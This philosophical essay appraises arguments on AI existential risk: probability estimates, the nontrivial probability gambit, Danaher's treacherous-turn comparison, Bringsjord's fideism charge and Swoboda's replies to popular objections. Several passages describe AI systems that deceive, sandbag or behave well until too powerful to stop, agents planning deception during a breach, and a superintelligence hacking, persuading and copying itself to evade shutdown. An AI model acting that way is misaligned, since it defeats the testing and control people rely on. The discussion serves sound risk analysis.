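One commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* "guffawed" at Thorstad's total of 0.00002% and advised people to practise estimating probabilities. Another agreed that some of the reviewers' numbers were ridiculous, but pointed out that there is nothing wrong with extreme credences in principle. Someone who considers millions of mutually exclusive possibilities has to give most of them a tiny probability.

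We are often entitled to such confidence. We can say that a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning because we know how many tickets there are and how the draw works. Thorstad's figure is the product of six judgements about human beings and machines that don't exist yet, and he has to allow that some of them may be badly wrong.

Suppose he thinks there is a small chance that Carlsmith's reasoning is sound and the risk is 5%. For the overall risk to be no more than one in five million, that chance can't exceed one in 250,000, since 5% of 1/250,000 is 1/5,000,000. If he uses the superforecasters' 1% instead, the limit is one in 50,000.

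Thorstad could answer that nobody has to give weight to every opinion. An astrologer's forecast of disaster, for example, should not affect anyone's credences. But Carlsmith's argument deserves some weight, because Thorstad agrees with several of its premises and the other three philosophers who scored it gave overall probabilities of 2% or more. Finding gaps in such an argument does not justify odds of 250,000 to 1 against its conclusion.

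A credence this low should also rise quickly as evidence comes in. If the dishonest behaviour of recent AI agents were ten times as likely in a world where alignment is difficult as in one where it isn't, Thorstad's 0.1% for that premise would become about 1%, and his total would rise to about one in 500,000. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and he might think the behaviour is almost equally likely in both worlds.

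The arguments he has given don't seem to support a figure as low as one in five million. He doesn't need to defend that figure, since his published papers on AI argue for a low credence without relying on it. Even if the right figure were one in a thousand, Carlsmith's original estimate would be fifty times too high.

### Whether a 1% chance is enough

Some defenders of longtermism say that a claim need not be probable to matter. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell writes that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, which means weighting each possibility by its probability. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog calculates that if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives.

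Thorstad calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. He mainly objects to its use in defending the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and then stay very low for a very long time. Without such a fall, preventing one catastrophe would achieve much less, since another would probably follow. He says the versions of the hypothesis that make preventing catastrophe most valuable combine several strong claims: that risk is perhaps 10% to 20% this century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. He sees no reason to assume that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%.

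He makes three objections to the gambit. One is that anyone can name other possibilities with enormous stakes, some of which support the opposite conclusion. Pascal's wager is the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, and it has the same familiar problem, since another possible god might punish believers. Only argument about which possibilities are more plausible can settle the matter.

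Each use of the gambit also lowers a plan's expected value. If the plan's value depends on five independent claims all being true, and each is given a 1% probability, its expected value falls by a factor of ten billion. Repeated use can make even an enormous expected value small.

Some theories of rational choice ignore possibilities below some threshold of probability. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that people wear seat belts to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending has a larger chance, at least 1 in 100,000, of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad thinks the real probabilities may be far lower once we multiply in the uncertain claims about the future and about ethics. Greaves and MacAskill also assume that the catastrophe has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, which is the point in dispute. If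 its probability is one in five million, spending can't have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it.

Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that he was using illustrative numbers to explain how expected value works, and hadn't tried to persuade anyone who thought the right probability was negligible. The paper he was criticising had argued that the time of perils hypothesis was probably false and the case for it inconclusive, which would leave plenty of room for a probability of 1%. He had also made an exception for opposite possibilities that cancel out, and he finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

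Chappell is right that "inconclusive" does not mean "negligible", but a figure of 1% still needs support, as any other number does, and Thorstad is right to insist on this. The remaining dispute, as another commenter noted, is whether the time of perils deserves a very low credence, perhaps below one in 10,000.

The gambit is less important for AI risk than for longtermism. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be about 80 million, which would justify a serious effort to prevent it without counting 10⁵² future people. At one in five million, the expected number would be about 1,600. But the gambit doesn't answer the charge of exaggeration. Someone who defends an estimate of 10% by saying that 1% would be enough to justify action is arguing about what we should do, not about how large the risk is.

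### When good behaviour proves nothing

A developer might hope to lower the probability of catastrophe by testing AI systems thoroughly before release. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, examines a reply that seems to make such tests worthless. Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals could pretend to be less capable than it is, or behave well until it was too powerful to stop, which he calls the treacherous turn.

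Danaher compares this with a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that a perfectly good God would not allow pointless suffering, and that much suffering appears pointless. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to infer that it is pointless, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. In both debates, one side argues that we can't infer how things are from how they seem, because a vastly superior mind is involved.

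Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. Someone who finds an injured child in a forest should obviously help, but a sceptical theist seems unable to rule out that the suffering is necessary for some greater good. Danaher argues similarly that if an AI's good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe, then a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be a superintelligence waiting for a chance to act.

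Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps the treacherous turn leads to absurd suspicions, and we should go on relying on careful tests. Or perhaps Bostrom is right about how little we could know, and people should be much more frightened than Bostrom is and stop AI research at once. Danaher says he sympathizes with people who worry about AI, and that legitimate concerns could survive his criticism.

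In Bayesian terms, good behaviour is worthless as evidence only if a deceptive AI is just as likely to behave well as an honest one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive, and that an honest system would pass every test. If a deceptive system would also pass every test, the probability of deception stays at 10% however many tests there are. But if a deceptive system had an independent 5% chance of revealing its deception in each test, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred. After a hundred passes, the probability that the system is deceptive would be about one in 1,500.

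Researchers can investigate how often a deceptive system would give itself away. They can deliberately train a model to hide a goal and see which tests reveal it. The debate about God allows no such experiment, because nobody can create a universe with a known purpose. Researchers can also read what agents write as they reason, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did when they found deception planned in plain English. Some systems are also unlikely to be perfect deceivers because their abilities are so limited, such as a car that can barely recognise a bicycle.

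This research can only find deceptions that failed, and a more capable system might make fewer mistakes or recognise the tests. Repeated tests that share a weakness also provide much less evidence than independent ones. So Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to trust a long record of good behaviour completely, especially in very capable systems, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI *is* deceptive. In the example, perfect deception kept the probability at 10%, a figure that would still need to be justified.

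### Belief in the singularity as faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) make a harsher comparison with religion. They call people who believe that machines vastly more intelligent than humans will arrive within a century fideists, meaning that they hold this belief on faith, with little or no evidence.

Bringsjord and colleagues consider claims about important, unseen events in the distant past or future, such as the miracles of Christianity. They hold that believing such a claim is reasonable only if it is supported by a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable, or by direct observation, perhaps with some deduction added. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the case for expecting one depends on the three premises of Chalmers's version of Good's argument, which lead from human-level AI to superintelligence.

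They accepted that the argument was valid but denied that its premises were probable. Their main evidence was that computers in 2012 could not write programs even at the level of "a mediocre novice", though they conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". They also complained that nobody had explained what a superintelligence could compute that people could not compute more slowly. They granted that the singularity might happen even if everyone who believed in it did so on faith.

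The writer Vernor Vinge, who had predicted the singularity in 1993, replied in the same volume that simple programming tasks like those Bringsjord and colleagues described sounded achievable with the software of the time. He thought strict proof was of little use in predicting technology, and that people should instead consider a range of scenarios and watch for signs of each. Later events support him on programming, since AI now writes most of the code at one of the companies developing it. This removes the best evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues gave against human-level AI, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence is coming.

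Their standard is also too easy to meet in one respect, because three premises can each be probable while the conclusion is not. If each has a probability of 60%, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 22%, and they give the conclusion no more support than that. The standard is too hard to meet in another respect, because it excludes ordinary inference from partial evidence, which is how people predict elections and epidemics. Such evidence can justify assigning a probability to an outcome without justifying the belief that it will happen. Carlsmith never claimed that a catastrophe would happen, and a credence of 5% does not require faith, though it can still be too high.

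### Three popular arguments against worrying

Some objections to AI risk are common in newspapers but rare in philosophy journals. Swoboda and colleagues set out three as premises and conclusions and found that none gives a compelling reason to dismiss or neglect the risk. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The paper takes existential risk to mean extinction, which leaves out futures in which people survive but hold no power.

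Thorstad uses only one of the three arguments, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is doing now. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 blog post of his as an example. In it, he argues that companies can use such talk to appear responsible while avoiding pressure over present harms, and that politicians can use it to hide their own failures.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's current problems. In 2024, California's governor signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Investment in AI did rise sharply along with concern about extinction, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some distraction, since a measure that reduces bias may do nothing about extinction.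 Even so, the argument would have no bearing on the size of the risk, because a warning can distract people even when it is true.

The argument from human frailty is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so we should work on those failings and not worry much about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every disaster involving technology counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is empty. Anyone who specifies which failings matter may have to study the extreme scenarios after all.

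The checkpoints argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for energy and chips, or that people could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could obtain resources by hacking and persuasion, and could copy itself to avoid being switched off. They think people have a better chance of stopping it before building it, but may not recognise the danger or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

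Thorstad's case does not use the arguments from frailty or checkpoints, so their failure does little to weaken it. His closest argument to these is that slow progress would give people longer to react. Swoboda and colleagues' reply about hacking and persuasion assumes an AI that far exceeds people in almost every ability, and Thorstad doubts that such a system will exist.
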